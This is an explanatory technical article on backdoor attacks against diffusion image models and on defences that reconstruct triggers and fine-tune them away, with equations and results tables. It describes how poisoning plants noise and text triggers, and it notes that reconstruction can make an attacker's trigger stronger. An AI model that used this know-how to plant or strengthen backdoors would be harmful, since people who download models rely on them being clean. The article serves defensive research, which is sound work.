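# Removing backdoors from diffusion models while preserving image generation quality

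## How a backdoor works in a diffusion model and what a repair must achieve

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images or other data by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that turns text prompts into images, is one example. Training a diffusion model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so many users download one that someone else trained, often from the sharing site Hugging Face, and adapt it for their own use.

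Whoever trained the model may have planted a backdoor in it, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model produces ordinary pictures from ordinary inputs, but when the trigger is present it produces the attacker's target, which may be one fixed image, a kind of object or an artistic style. Repairing the model means changing its weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) so that the trigger stops working and the model stays usable.

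### How a diffusion model generates an image

Training runs the process backwards. It takes a clean picture $x_0$ and mixes in Gaussian noise over $T$ steps, typically 1,000, shrinking the picture slightly each time so that the total does not grow. A schedule fixes in advance how much noise, $\beta_t$, goes in at step $t$. With $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$, the noised picture at any step has a simple closed form:

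$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, with one number for each pixel and colour channel. Early on, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and $x_t$ is nearly the picture. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the picture and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71. By the last step, $\bar\alpha_T$ is close to 0 and the picture is no longer recognisable.

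The network receives $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and estimates the noise $\epsilon$. Its training loss is the squared error $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. Most of the models covered here use a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse representation and expands it again, with skip connections that carry the fine detail across.

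To generate a new picture, the program draws pure noise $x_T$ and works back down to $x_0$. At each step it subtracts a scaled portion of the estimated noise and, except at the last step, adds a small dose of fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

A sampler is a rule for stepping from noise to image. The rule above is the one used by DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models), and it needs all of the steps. DDIM, a later variant, needs only about 50. Other fast samplers treat generation as an ordinary differential equation and solve it numerically, without adding new noise at each step. Some backdoors work with one sampler and fail with another.

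A prompt steers the process through two further parts, a text encoder and the cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). For each location in the image, a cross-attention layer computes a query vector from the current image features. For each token vector $c$, it computes a key $W_K c$ and a value $W_V c$. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the layer adds to that location. The word "red" can thus affect the region that is becoming a car without affecting the sky. Because the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ determine how a word affects the image, they are a convenient place to plant or remove a backdoor.

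### Noise triggers

A noise trigger sits in the random noise from which generation starts: a grey square in one corner, say, or a faint cartoon figure spread over the whole field. To make it work, the attacker trains the network on a second noising process alongside the ordinary one. The second process leads from the target image to noise that contains the trigger, so that its reversal leads from triggered noise to the target. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, put the three attacks that defenders have mostly tested against into one common form:

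$$x_t=a_t\,x_0+b_t\,\epsilon+r_t\cdot\text{trigger}$$

In this formula $x_0$ is the attacker's target. Setting $r_t=0$, with the usual values for the other two coefficients, gives back the ordinary process. The attacks differ in their coefficients:

| Attack | $a_t$ (target) | $b_t$ (noise) | $r_t$ (trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ | $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ |
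| TrojDiff | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | $\gamma\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ | $(1-\gamma)\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ |
| VillanDiffusion, on DDPM and latent models | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ | $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ |
| VillanDiffusion, on score-based models | 1 | grows with $t$ | equal to $b_t$ |

BadDiffusion comes from Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*. Its target and trigger coefficients add up to one, so the trigger fades in exactly as the target fades out, and the last step consists of the trigger plus noise at full strength. The network's training goal on poisoned examples changes to match. It must now predict the noise plus a multiple of the trigger, and that multiple simplifies to $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$, or roughly one half at the noisy end. On a triggered input each denoising step therefore subtracts some of the trigger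 along with the noise, and the target emerges. The sampling code stays as it was. (The same offset in the network's output is what trigger inversion, the reconstruction of a trigger from the model alone, looks for.)

The attack requires little poisoned data and little training. Chou and colleagues started from a clean public model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and fine-tuned it for 50 passes over the data. Poisoning 5% of the training examples was enough to implant the backdoor for most of their combinations of trigger and target, and in some cases ten passes were enough.

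*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) mixes trigger and noise in proportions set by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which keeps the input roughly within its normal range. For a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole field, it uses $\gamma=0.6$, or 40% trigger. Halfway through the schedule, at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the noise then has a weight of 0.42 and the trigger 0.28, compared with 0.71 and 0.29 in BadDiffusion. For a white square in the corner, $\gamma$ is a mask with a value of 0.1 inside the square and 1 outside it, where the noise is unchanged. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) identifies the triggered noise at which each process ends as the key difference between the two attacks. It adds that BadDiffusion reuses the noise schedule for its trigger, while TrojDiff has a separate one.

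TrojDiff also widened the choice of target. Besides one fixed image, it can make the model produce varied members of a class from its own training data (horses, in the CIFAR-10 tests) or from elsewhere (handwritten eights). But its backdoor is harder to trigger because someone has to switch by hand to a special sampling procedure, as An, Chou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Elijah*, an early method for detecting and removing backdoors. An attacker who can supply the noise but cannot change the code would do better with BadDiffusion.

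*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) generalises BadDiffusion to other samplers and model families. These families include latent diffusion models, which run the process on a compressed version of the image, and score-based models, which add increasingly strong noise without scaling down the image's pixel values. For DDPM, VillanDiffusion keeps BadDiffusion's noising formula but changes the training objective. The network must learn a trigger offset twice as large for a sampler that adds no fresh noise as for the standard random sampler. BadDiffusion trains only the smaller offset, which Chou and colleagues say explains its poor results with differential-equation samplers.

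A repair has to change the model's weights, because clipping pixel values to their legal range at every denoising step does not reliably stop the backdoor. The BadDiffusion experiments in 2022 had suggested that clipping was enough, since it spoiled the target image and hardly affected clean ones. But when VillanDiffusion tested clipping with the newer samplers in 2023, in most cases clean images got worse and the backdoor survived.

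Noise triggers are limited in practice because someone must control the starting noise or, in inpainting (filling in the missing part of a picture), the damaged picture given to the model. Ordinary users of an image service usually control neither, but they do control the prompt.

### Text triggers

A text trigger is a character, word or phrase in the prompt. An attacker can usually plant one without changing the noising process, by training on captions that contain the trigger, paired with the target. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) describes this poisoning of training pairs as the common principle of the text attacks it surveys. The attacks differ in which part of the model carries the backdoor, and a repair has to act on that part. Four of these attacks recur in the literature on removal.

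*Rickrolling the Artist*, by Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), puts the backdoor in the text encoder. When a prompt contains an inconspicuous non-Latin character, the encoder outputs the vectors of a different prompt that the attacker chose. The U-Net is clean and generates an image from those vectors.

BadT2I (Zhai et al., 2023) trains the U-Net on poisoned caption-image pairs to implant the backdoor there. The text encoder stays clean, so inspecting it alone would not reveal the backdoor.

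VillanDiffusion also has a text version. For this version, Chou and colleagues froze the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1-4 and trained the rest of the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a network instead of retraining all of it. The backdoor is in those matrices, which people routinely share as separate files.

EvilEdit puts the backdoor in the cross-attention layers by rewriting the projection matrices so that the trigger's vectors affect the image as the target's vectors would. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes this as model editing used as an attack, because the attacker changes selected weights directly.

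A defender who suspects only the text encoder could replace it with a clean public copy, if one exists. This would remove the backdoor described in *Rickrolling the Artist* but would not affect one in the U-Net.

A frozen encoder also limits the attacker, because the U-Net can respond to a trigger only if the trigger noticeably changes the prompt's vectors. Chou and colleagues tested ten triggers, measuring how similar each caption's vectors were with and without the trigger. The invented word "mignneko" changed the vectors a good deal in both of their datasets and worked well in both. "Anonymous" worked on descriptions of celebrity faces, where it changed the vectors, but did badly on Pokémon captions, where it barely changed them. When a caption's vectors are similar with and without the trigger, the model produces the target about equally often in both cases, which would expose the attack.

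### What the defender has to work with

Researchers usually assume that the defender has the model's weights but doesn't know the trigger, the target or the attack method. An and colleagues allow the defender at most 10% of the original training data, and Jiang and colleagues also assume a limited amount. Both groups also test their methods with no real data. Some methods for text triggers assume that the defender already knows the trigger. Truong and Le also consider a defender who can see inputs, outputs and intermediate steps but not the weights. Such a defender may be able to detect a backdoor but cannot repair the weights.

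Discarding a backdoored model also discards everything useful it learned, as both An and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues object. Retraining from scratch needs the full dataset and far more computing than a repair. A company that has already fine-tuned the model and built a paid service on it would lose that work too, and a replacement from a similar source might also contain a backdoor. For a user who has only just downloaded the model, however, discarding it may well be sensible.

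A defender can generate clean training data for the repair by running the suspect model on ordinary noise. This works because a backdoored diffusion model still makes good clean images. It has to, since the attack scenario assumes that users check image quality before they accept a download. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with DDPM, a model fine-tuned on clean data had an FID of 4.60, and the backdoored versions averaged between 4.61 and 4.80. FID measures distance from real images, so lower is better. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the backdoored models did slightly better than the clean one. A backdoored classifier can't supply training images in this way because it outputs labels. An and colleagues found that their removal method worked as well with generated images as with the same amount of real data. Jiang and colleagues used 6,000 generated images to repair each CIFAR-10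 model and 3,000 for models of larger, 256-pixel faces.

The quality of the supply varies. When Chou and colleagues used VillanDiffusion to attack a model that generates those larger faces, FID on clean images rose by about 25% to 85%, which they attributed to too little training. The risk of including the trigger by accident also depends on the kind of trigger. Random noise will almost never contain a neat grey square, so images generated from fresh noise are safe to use against noise triggers. For a text-to-image model, the defender has to write prompts, and some of them may contain the trigger if it is an ordinary word.

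### The two goals and how researchers measure them

According to Chou and colleagues, the attacker wants high specificity, meaning that the trigger reliably produces the target, and high utility, meaning that the model otherwise performs normally. A repair should destroy the specificity and keep the utility. Achieving only one of these is of little use, since a model that generates only noise has no working backdoor but can't generate usable images either.

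The main measure of the backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered generations that show the attacker's target. A good repair brings it close to zero. Researchers check for the target in different ways depending on what it is. If it is one fixed image, they compute the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the generated image and those of the target, and count a success when it falls below a threshold, which Jiang and colleagues set at 0.001. If the target is a class of images, they use a trained classifier, whose mistakes affect the measured ASR. The classifier in the TrojDiff tests recognised only 90% of genuine photographs of horses. If the target is an object or style that can appear in many different compositions, people may judge the images by eye.

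Experimenters can measure the attack success rate (ASR) of a repaired model because they planted the backdoor and can test with the real trigger. A defender in practice knows neither the trigger nor the target, so they cannot compute ASR.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure, and reaches 1 when they are identical. Researchers in this field usually compare a triggered output with the target image, so a successful repair lowers SSIM. SSIM measures the degree of similarity, while ASR only counts how many images fall on either side of a threshold.

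For the quality of clean images the standard measure is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. A pretrained image-recognition network converts a set of real images and a set of generated ones into feature vectors. The researcher then computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set and takes the distance between them:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

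A lower FID is better. Because FID compares whole sets of images, it rises when the images lose variety as well as when they lose sharpness. It also depends on the number of images used, which ranges from 2,048 in An and colleagues' experiments to 50,000 in Chen and colleagues', so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

FID doesn't measure how well an image matches its prompt, so for text-to-image models researchers also use the CLIP score. CLIP is a network trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The score is the similarity between the prompt's vector and the generated image's vector, and a higher score means the image fits the prompt better. CLIP-IQA uses the same network to rate how good a single image looks without a reference image. It checks whether the image's vector is closer to that of a phrase like "good photo" or to that of its opposite.

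None of these measures shows whether a repaired model generates the right image when the prompt contains a trigger. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog on a beach and contains a trigger whose target is a cat. A repaired model scores a perfect zero on ASR whether it draws the dog or a grey smear. Average Similarity to Benign (ASB) distinguishes the two cases by measuring how close the repaired model's output on a triggered prompt is to the image it should have made without the trigger. Higher scores are better.

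## Reconstructing or locating the trigger

In most repairs, the defender runs the model with and without the trigger and changes the weights until the two runs no longer differ. This requires a triggered input, which the defender doesn't have, so the usual first step is to reconstruct a trigger, a process called trigger inversion. If the trigger is text, the defender may instead be able to locate it in a suspicious prompt.

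Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. For each output label, the defender searches for a pattern that makes other images receive that label. If one label needs an unusually small pattern, that label is probably the attacker's target. An and colleagues explain that this method does not carry over to diffusion models, which have no labels and no clean images of a victim class. Truong and Le point out that trying every possible target is also infeasible, because the target could be any image. Researchers have instead looked for signs of a trigger in the network's predicted noise and in the finished images.

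### The trigger's offset in the predicted noise

Elijah, An and colleagues' method, looks for the trigger offset that BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion train the network to add to its predicted noise. Let $\tau$ be a candidate trigger and $M$ the network. Suppose that triggered and clean inputs at step $t$ differ on average by $\lambda_t\tau$. If $\tau$ is a real trigger, the difference should survive the step, with a new scale:

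$$\mathbb{E}[M(x_t+\lambda_t\tau,\,t)]-\mathbb{E}[M(x_t,\,t)]=\lambda_{t-1}\tau$$

Two simplifications make this condition usable. Since the network predicts noise, its predictions on clean inputs average out to zero, and the second term disappears. An and colleagues also apply the condition only at the first denoising step, $t=T$. There the input is pure noise, which the defender can draw directly, and the whole trigger is present, so $\lambda_T=1$. At any later step they would have to run the model just to obtain the input. This leaves the loss

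$$L(\tau)=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)]-\lambda\tau\,\big\rVert$$

The method needs only the network and random noise. It starts from a random $\tau$, averages the network's predictions over a batch of noise samples (100 for 32-pixel images), and adjusts $\tau$ by gradient descent for up to 100 rounds. The output is a pattern the same size as the starting noise. The method also produces a pattern for a clean model, so An and colleagues then use the pattern to generate 16 images and check whether the images are suspiciously alike and free of noise.

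The number $\lambda$ is the fraction of the trigger that should reappear in the predicted noise. An and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models and chose 0.5, which gave the best detection. This value suits BadDiffusion, whose offset is about one half at the noisy end, so a trigger that raises a pixel by 1 raises the predicted noise there by about 0.5. Truong and Le later measured this scale for several combinations of trigger and target and found that it varied only slightly.

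Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, object that a fixed 0.5 is a guess that won't fit every attack. TrojDiff trains its network to predict the noise alone, with no trigger offset, and leaves the trigger to its special sampler. VillanDiffusion doubles the offset for samplers that add no fresh noise, which would put it near 1. This may be why Elijah's triggers did badly against that version in later tests. (Mo and colleagues also put BadDiffusion's own offset at 1 in the limit, but that would require a last step that replaces its input entirely with noise, which the standard schedule doesn't have.)

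Their own method, TERD, makes the offset cancel out. Suppose that on a triggered input the network predicts the noise plus some unknown multiple of the trigger. Combine the same trigger $r$ with two different noises, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and subtract each noise from the corresponding prediction. Both remainders are then the same multiple of the trigger, so the difference between them is zero whatever the multiple was. For a DDPM the loss is

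$$L(r)=\big\lVert\,[M(x_t(\epsilon_1,r),t)-\epsilon_1]-[M(x_t(\epsilon_2,r),t)-\epsilon_2]\,\big\rVert-w\lVert r\rVert$$

where $w$ is a small weight. The last term rewards larger patterns. Without it the search could settle on an all-zero pattern, since any well-trained network predicts ordinary noise about equally well both times. By the triangle inequality, half of the first term can never exceed the attacker's own average training loss. A real trigger therefore makes it small, but a small value doesn't prove that a pattern is a real trigger.

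The remaining obstacle is that the input $x_t$ contains a share of the target image, which the defender doesn't know. TERD deals with this in two stages. Within the last 1% of the noising process, the target's share is close to zero, so random noise can replace the target, and 3,000 updates give a rough trigger. TERD then feeds this trigger to the model, runs a fast 10-step sampler, and uses the resulting picture as the target for another 1,000 updates, which also include steps at the nearly clean end of the process.

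On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between reconstructed and real triggers, each of which consists of 3,072 numbers. TERD's triggers were closer to the real ones than Elijah's for all three attacks: 20.7 against 32.9 for BadDiffusion, 4.3 against 22.6 for TrojDiff, and 30.0 against 43.0 for VillanDiffusion. TERD's average distance was 21.9 with the first stage alone, 23.6 with the second alone and 18.3 with both. The reconstruction took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, under 1% of the time needed to train the model. TERD's weak point is probably the handover between the stages, because the second stage refines the rough trigger against the wrong image if that trigger doesn't yet produce the target.

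Truong and Le's method, PureDiffusion, goes back to the offset but uses it at up to 50 denoising steps instead of one:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big\lVert\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\tau,\epsilon),t)-\lambda_t\tau\,\big\rVert^2$$

They work out $\lambda_t$ for each step by matching the amount of trigger that denoising removes to the amount that the attacker's noising process adds. To obtain $x_t$, they run the model from triggered noise down to step $t$, then backpropagate through all of those steps. Because this is computationally demanding, they stop at 50 steps.

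The formula for $\lambda_t$ depends on the attack and the noise schedule. If defenders can't compute $\lambda_t$, Truong and Le suggest that they plant their own backdoor in a copy of the model and measure $\lambda_t$ there. They propose this for a defender who has no access to the weights, but it is hard to see how such a defender would train a copy or compute the gradients.

After 30 rounds with the offset loss, PureDiffusion switches to 500 rounds with a loss that compares two noises, much as TERD does. In an ablation, the offset loss alone gave triggers that produced the target 92.8% of the time but were at a distance of 29.8 from the real ones. The two-noise loss alone reduced the distance to 19.3, but the success rate was only 72.9%. Using the two losses in sequence gave a success rate of 93.1% and a distance of 18.3.

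Truong and Le also tested all three methods on triggers that they had picked for being hard to reconstruct. The table gives the share of generations that showed the target when they used the reconstructed trigger, for some of their DDPM models:

| Real trigger and target | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, cat | 91% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Tree, hat | 51% | 0% | 89% |
| Smaller stop sign, hat | 28% | 0% | 91% |
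| Larger stop sign, hat | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Second warning sign, cat | 12% | 0% | 79% |

Both older methods also struggled with the smaller stop sign when the attacker had poisoned only about 10% of the training data, and they improved at higher poisoning rates. An and colleagues detected and removed every backdoor at rates down to 5%, and Mo and colleagues detected every one down to 2%, but those experiments did not measure how often the reconstructed trigger produced the target, which is a stricter test than flagging the model as suspicious.

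PureDiffusion's trigger for the second warning sign worked only 56% of the time on a score-based model, though the other two methods scored zero there. These tests also predate newer attacks such as *TooBad* (2026), which optimises a faint trigger and blends it over the whole image.

### Searching for images that come out alike

Diff-Cleanse, from Jiang and colleagues, starts from what the attacker wants, which is a trigger that gives the same picture every time. The method adds a candidate pattern to a batch of random noises, generates the images in full, and converts each one into a CLIP vector $z_i$. For $n$ images, the first part of the loss is one minus their average similarity:

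$$\ell_s=1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

Gradient descent then changes the pattern to make the images more alike. It stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if the images are similar enough for Jiang and colleagues to call the model backdoored.

This loss alone isn't enough, because even a clean model has patterns that collapse its output. Jiang and colleagues call them natural triggers. They tend to produce a flat colour or meaningless noise, whereas an attacker's target is normally a picture that people can recognise. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an image's content is, separates the two cases fairly well, since it is very low for a black square and very high for random noise. The second part of the loss penalises an image with entropy $H_i$ only when it falls outside a broad range:

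$$\ell_e=\sum_i\big[\max(H_i-8.5,\,0)+\max(0.1-H_i,\,0)\big]$$

Narrowing the range to between 1.0 and 7.5 made little difference. Without the term, however, the share of models that Diff-Cleanse classified correctly against VillanDiffusion fell from 97% to 51%, and the success rate of its reconstructed triggers fell from 91% to 44%. In the failed cases, the search had found patterns that produced plain colours or noise. The term would presumably also steer the search away from a real backdoor whose target was a black square.

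Jiang and colleagues tested how often the triggers from Elijah and from Diff-Cleanse activated the backdoor:

| Attack and model | Elijah | Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 56% | 90% |
| BadDiffusion, celebrity faces | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion with differential-equation samplers, CIFAR-10 | 9% | 83% |
| VillanDiffusion with differential-equation samplers, celebrity faces | 0% | 95% |
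| VillanDiffusion, score-based model, CIFAR-10 | 12% | 88% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent model, celebrity faces | 0% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, one fixed target image | 100% | 100% |

The gap between detecting a backdoor and recovering a working trigger is widest for VillanDiffusion. Elijah sometimes classified these models correctly even when its trigger didn't work. For instance, it identified all of the score-based ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that such a classification is hard to trust in practice because the defender never sees the target. On TrojDiff, Elijah's triggers worked every time despite the missing offset, a better result than Mo and colleagues' objection would suggest.

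When TrojDiff's target was a whole class of images, such as horses, Diff-Cleanse's reconstructed triggers worked only 71% to 73% of the time. Images of horses vary more than copies of one picture, so a loss that rewards similar outputs gives weaker guidance. Each update is fairly slow because the method has to generate complete images, but a whole reconstruction on CIFAR-10 took only 2 to 8 minutes on a V100 GPU.

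### Locating a trigger in a prompt

A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a defender can search for a text trigger word by word. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first identifies suspicious prompts from their cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each token affects each part of the image. In a triggered prompt, the other tokens' maps become similar in shape to the trigger's map. The method then finds the trigger by binary search, repeatedly cutting the prompt in half and checking which half still produces the same picture.

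Take the prompt "a phôto of a dog", an example from *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors. The accented letter is the trigger, and the backdoored model draws a cat. If each word counts as one token, the search runs as follows:

1. The full prompt gives a cat, which becomes the reference image.
2. "a phôto" also gives a cat. Its similarity to the reference is above the threshold, so the search drops "of a dog".
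3. "a" gives some unrelated picture, so the search turns to the other half.
4. "phôto" gives a cat again. Only one token is left, and the search returns it as the trigger.

If neither half matches the reference, the method treats the prompt as a false alarm. Each halving requires at most two new images, so a 16-token prompt needs at most eight in addition to the reference.

Wang and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 harmless prompts, with eight triggers each from *Rickrolling the Artist* and VillanDiffusion. The best F1 score was 86.4%, achieved by comparing images with CLIP at a similarity threshold of 0.85. F1 combines precision (the share of reported triggers that are real) with recall (the share of real triggers that are found). On a consumer graphics card, the search took about 39 seconds per prompt, compared with 14 seconds to generate one image.

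The search assumes that half a prompt still produces the target as long as it contains the trigger. This is reasonable for single characters, because the accented letter in the *BlackMirror* tests worked in various positions and phrasings. But some triggers consist of more than one word. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists "bq teacher", an EvilEdit trigger whose target is a policeman, along with triggers based on a sentence's grammatical pattern. If the cut falls between "bq" and "teacher", neither half may produce a policeman, and the search would wrongly dismiss the prompt as a false alarm. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) ties the trigger to a meaning that many paraphrases share, so there is no single token to find.

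The search can also report a false trigger if the detector flags a harmless prompt by mistake. If it flagged "a photo of a dog", for example, the search might well report "dog" as a trigger, because "of a dog" probably gives much the same picture.

A newer method keeps the prompt in one piece. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes replacing one token at a time with several words that carry little meaning. If $S$ is a score for how suspicious the model's behaviour is on a prompt $p$, the score for token $i$ is

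$$C_i=S(p)-\operatorname{median}_{v}\,S(p\text{ with token }i\text{ replaced by }v)$$

A token counts as part of the trigger if replacing it lowers the suspicion by more than a set amount. The median guards against a substitute that happens to interact with the backdoor. This replacement test should work better than halving for "bq teacher", since replacing either word would break up the pair.

Both methods work only once someone uses the trigger in a prompt. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes how to avoid this for LoRA files by scanning the entire vocabulary for tokens that set off a backdoor.

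### Many triggers for one backdoor

A reconstructed noise trigger usually looks unlike the real one, even when it works. An and colleagues noticed this in 2023 and concluded that the planted trigger is not precise. The search method also partly explains the mismatch, since Jiang and colleagues put no limits on the pattern's colour, size or shape, and their loss depends only on its effect on the images.

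The rest of the explanation is what the network learned. BadDiffusion adds full-strength noise to the trigger, so the network never receives a clean trigger during training. It has to respond to a broad range of noisy inputs around the trigger, and other patterns can push an input into the same range. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a "trigger space" that contains many triggers.

Truong and Le's figures show that a reconstructed trigger can work well without closely resembling the real one. For the house trigger with the cat as target, Elijah's reconstruction was more than twice as far from the real trigger as TERD's (29.3 compared with 13.9), yet it produced the target almost as often (91% compared with 94%). In nearly half of their scenarios, PureDiffusion's reconstruction produced the target more often than the attacker's own trigger did. An attacker could therefore use reconstruction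 to strengthen a trigger. When Truong and Le used their method on an existing trigger, the improved version succeeded every time on a model with 20 rounds of backdoor training, while the original reached only about 90% after 100 rounds.

Text triggers spread in a similar way. In the *TokenScanner* experiments, most fragments of multi-token triggers also activated the backdoor, as did most tokens whose vectors lie close to the trigger's. Vectors are often close because the tokens are similar in meaning or spelling.

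The defender therefore doesn't need an exact reconstruction. Jiang and colleagues' pruning removed backdoors even when the reconstructed trigger rarely activated them. But a repair that disables only the reconstructed trigger could leave other working triggers in place, possibly including the attacker's. Testing the repaired model with the attacker's trigger would show only whether that trigger still works.

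## Fine-tuning against a reconstructed trigger

A defender who has a reconstructed trigger can add it to random noise and train the model to treat the result as ordinary noise. Elijah, the first method to repair diffusion models this way, uses three losses, which An and colleagues developed by correcting the faults of a simpler one.

### The three losses

Let $M$ be the network under repair, $\tau$ the reconstructed trigger and $\epsilon$ fresh random noise. The simplest approach is to compare the network's predictions with and without the trigger at the first denoising step, $T$, and to minimise the difference:

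$$\lVert M(\epsilon+\tau,T)-M(\epsilon,T)\rVert$$

Both predictions come from weights that the repair is changing, so either can move toward the other. Suppose that at one pixel the network predicts 0.2 for some noise and 0.7 for the same noise with the trigger. The loss at that pixel falls to zero whether both predictions become 0.2 or both become 0.7. In the second case, the model would treat ordinary noise as if it contained the trigger, and any user might get the attacker's target.

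An and colleagues therefore copy the network before the repair and freeze the copy, $M_0$, as a fixed reference. This gives what can be called the trigger loss:

$$L_{\text{trigger}}=\lVert M(\epsilon+\tau,T)-M_0(\epsilon,T)\rVert$$

In the example, the reference now stays at 0.2, so the triggered prediction has to move there. The frozen copy still contains the backdoor, but this does no harm because the copy only receives noise without the trigger.

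The trigger loss places no constraint on clean inputs. Since the same weights process clean and triggered noise, correcting one could disturb the other. A clean loss holds the network's ordinary predictions to those of the frozen copy:

$$L_{\text{clean}}=\lVert M(\epsilon,T)-M_0(\epsilon,T)\rVert$$

After only 20 updates with these two losses, the attacker's trigger stopped working, but a second inversion found another pattern that produced the target. An and colleagues considered training for longer but warned that many more updates could seriously damage image quality. One likely reason is that both losses use pure noise at step $T$, so they don't directly protect the steps that form the image.

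Their solution was to add the ordinary diffusion loss on clean pictures. The total is a plain sum with equal weights:

$$L=L_{\text{trigger}}+L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{diffusion}}$$

The diffusion loss is computed on images, either 10% of the original training data or the same number generated by the suspect model. It can't replace the other two losses, because fine-tuning on clean data alone left the attack success rate close to 100%.

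The repair runs as follows:

1. Copy the network and freeze the copy.
2. Take a batch of clean pictures and draw a batch of random noise.
3. Run the trainable network at step $T$ on the noise, and again on the noise plus the trigger.
4. Run the frozen copy at step $T$ on the noise alone.
5. Compute the trigger and clean losses from these predictions, and the diffusion loss from the pictures.
6. Add the three losses, update the trainable network by gradient descent, and return to step 2.

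In one BadDiffusion model with a stop sign as the trigger and a hat as the target, this brought the attack success rate to zero within five passes over the data.

Training at step $T$ is enough, which is a little surprising. In a standard DDPM, the first sampling step subtracts only about 2% of the predicted noise, so correcting that step alone should barely affect the final image. The correction presumably carries over to later steps because the network uses the same weights at every step.

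### Results on 296 backdoored models

An and colleagues tested Elijah in 2023 on 296 backdoored models, covering BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion and 13 samplers. The table gives the average change for each group, relative to the backdoored model before repair:

| Attack and model | Attack success rate | SSIM to the target | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −99% | 0% |
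| BadDiffusion, celebrity faces | −100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | −100% | −96% | +4% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | −100% | −96% | +3% |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model, CIFAR-10 | −96% | −90% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent model, celebrity faces | −100% | −99% | −31% |
| VillanDiffusion, differential-equation samplers, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −100% | +17% |
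| Average of the groups | −99% | −97% | +3% |

Removal worked well, and SSIM fell, which confirms that triggered images no longer resembled the target. Removal was weakest on the score-based models, where about 4% of the original success rate remained.

The average FID increase of 3% is less informative because it depends heavily on the latent models, without which it would be 8.5%. FID on the latent models probably improved because the VillanDiffusion attack had damaged their clean images, and the repair gave them more training on clean pictures. These figures compare the repaired model with the backdoored one, so they don't show whether the repaired model is as good as the original was before the attack. Within the last group, the increase also varied by sampler, from 14% with DDIM to 25% with PNDM and Heun.

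An and colleagues attribute the larger increases partly to the size of the face models and partly to some models' sensitivity to training on small datasets. They computed each FID from 2,048 images and ran the repair once per model, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

Their test of different poisoning rates suggests how large that variation can be. They repaired BadDiffusion models with between 5% and 90% of the training data poisoned, and the attack success rate fell by 100% every time. The FID changes followed no clear pattern:

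| Poisoning rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in FID | −7% | +18% | −3% | +15% | +20% | −11% | −7% |

They also varied the size of a TrojDiff trigger, a white square, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels. The repair again removed every backdoor, and FID rose by 2% to 11%. The largest increase came with the 6-by-6 square, so a bigger trigger didn't always lead to a larger increase.

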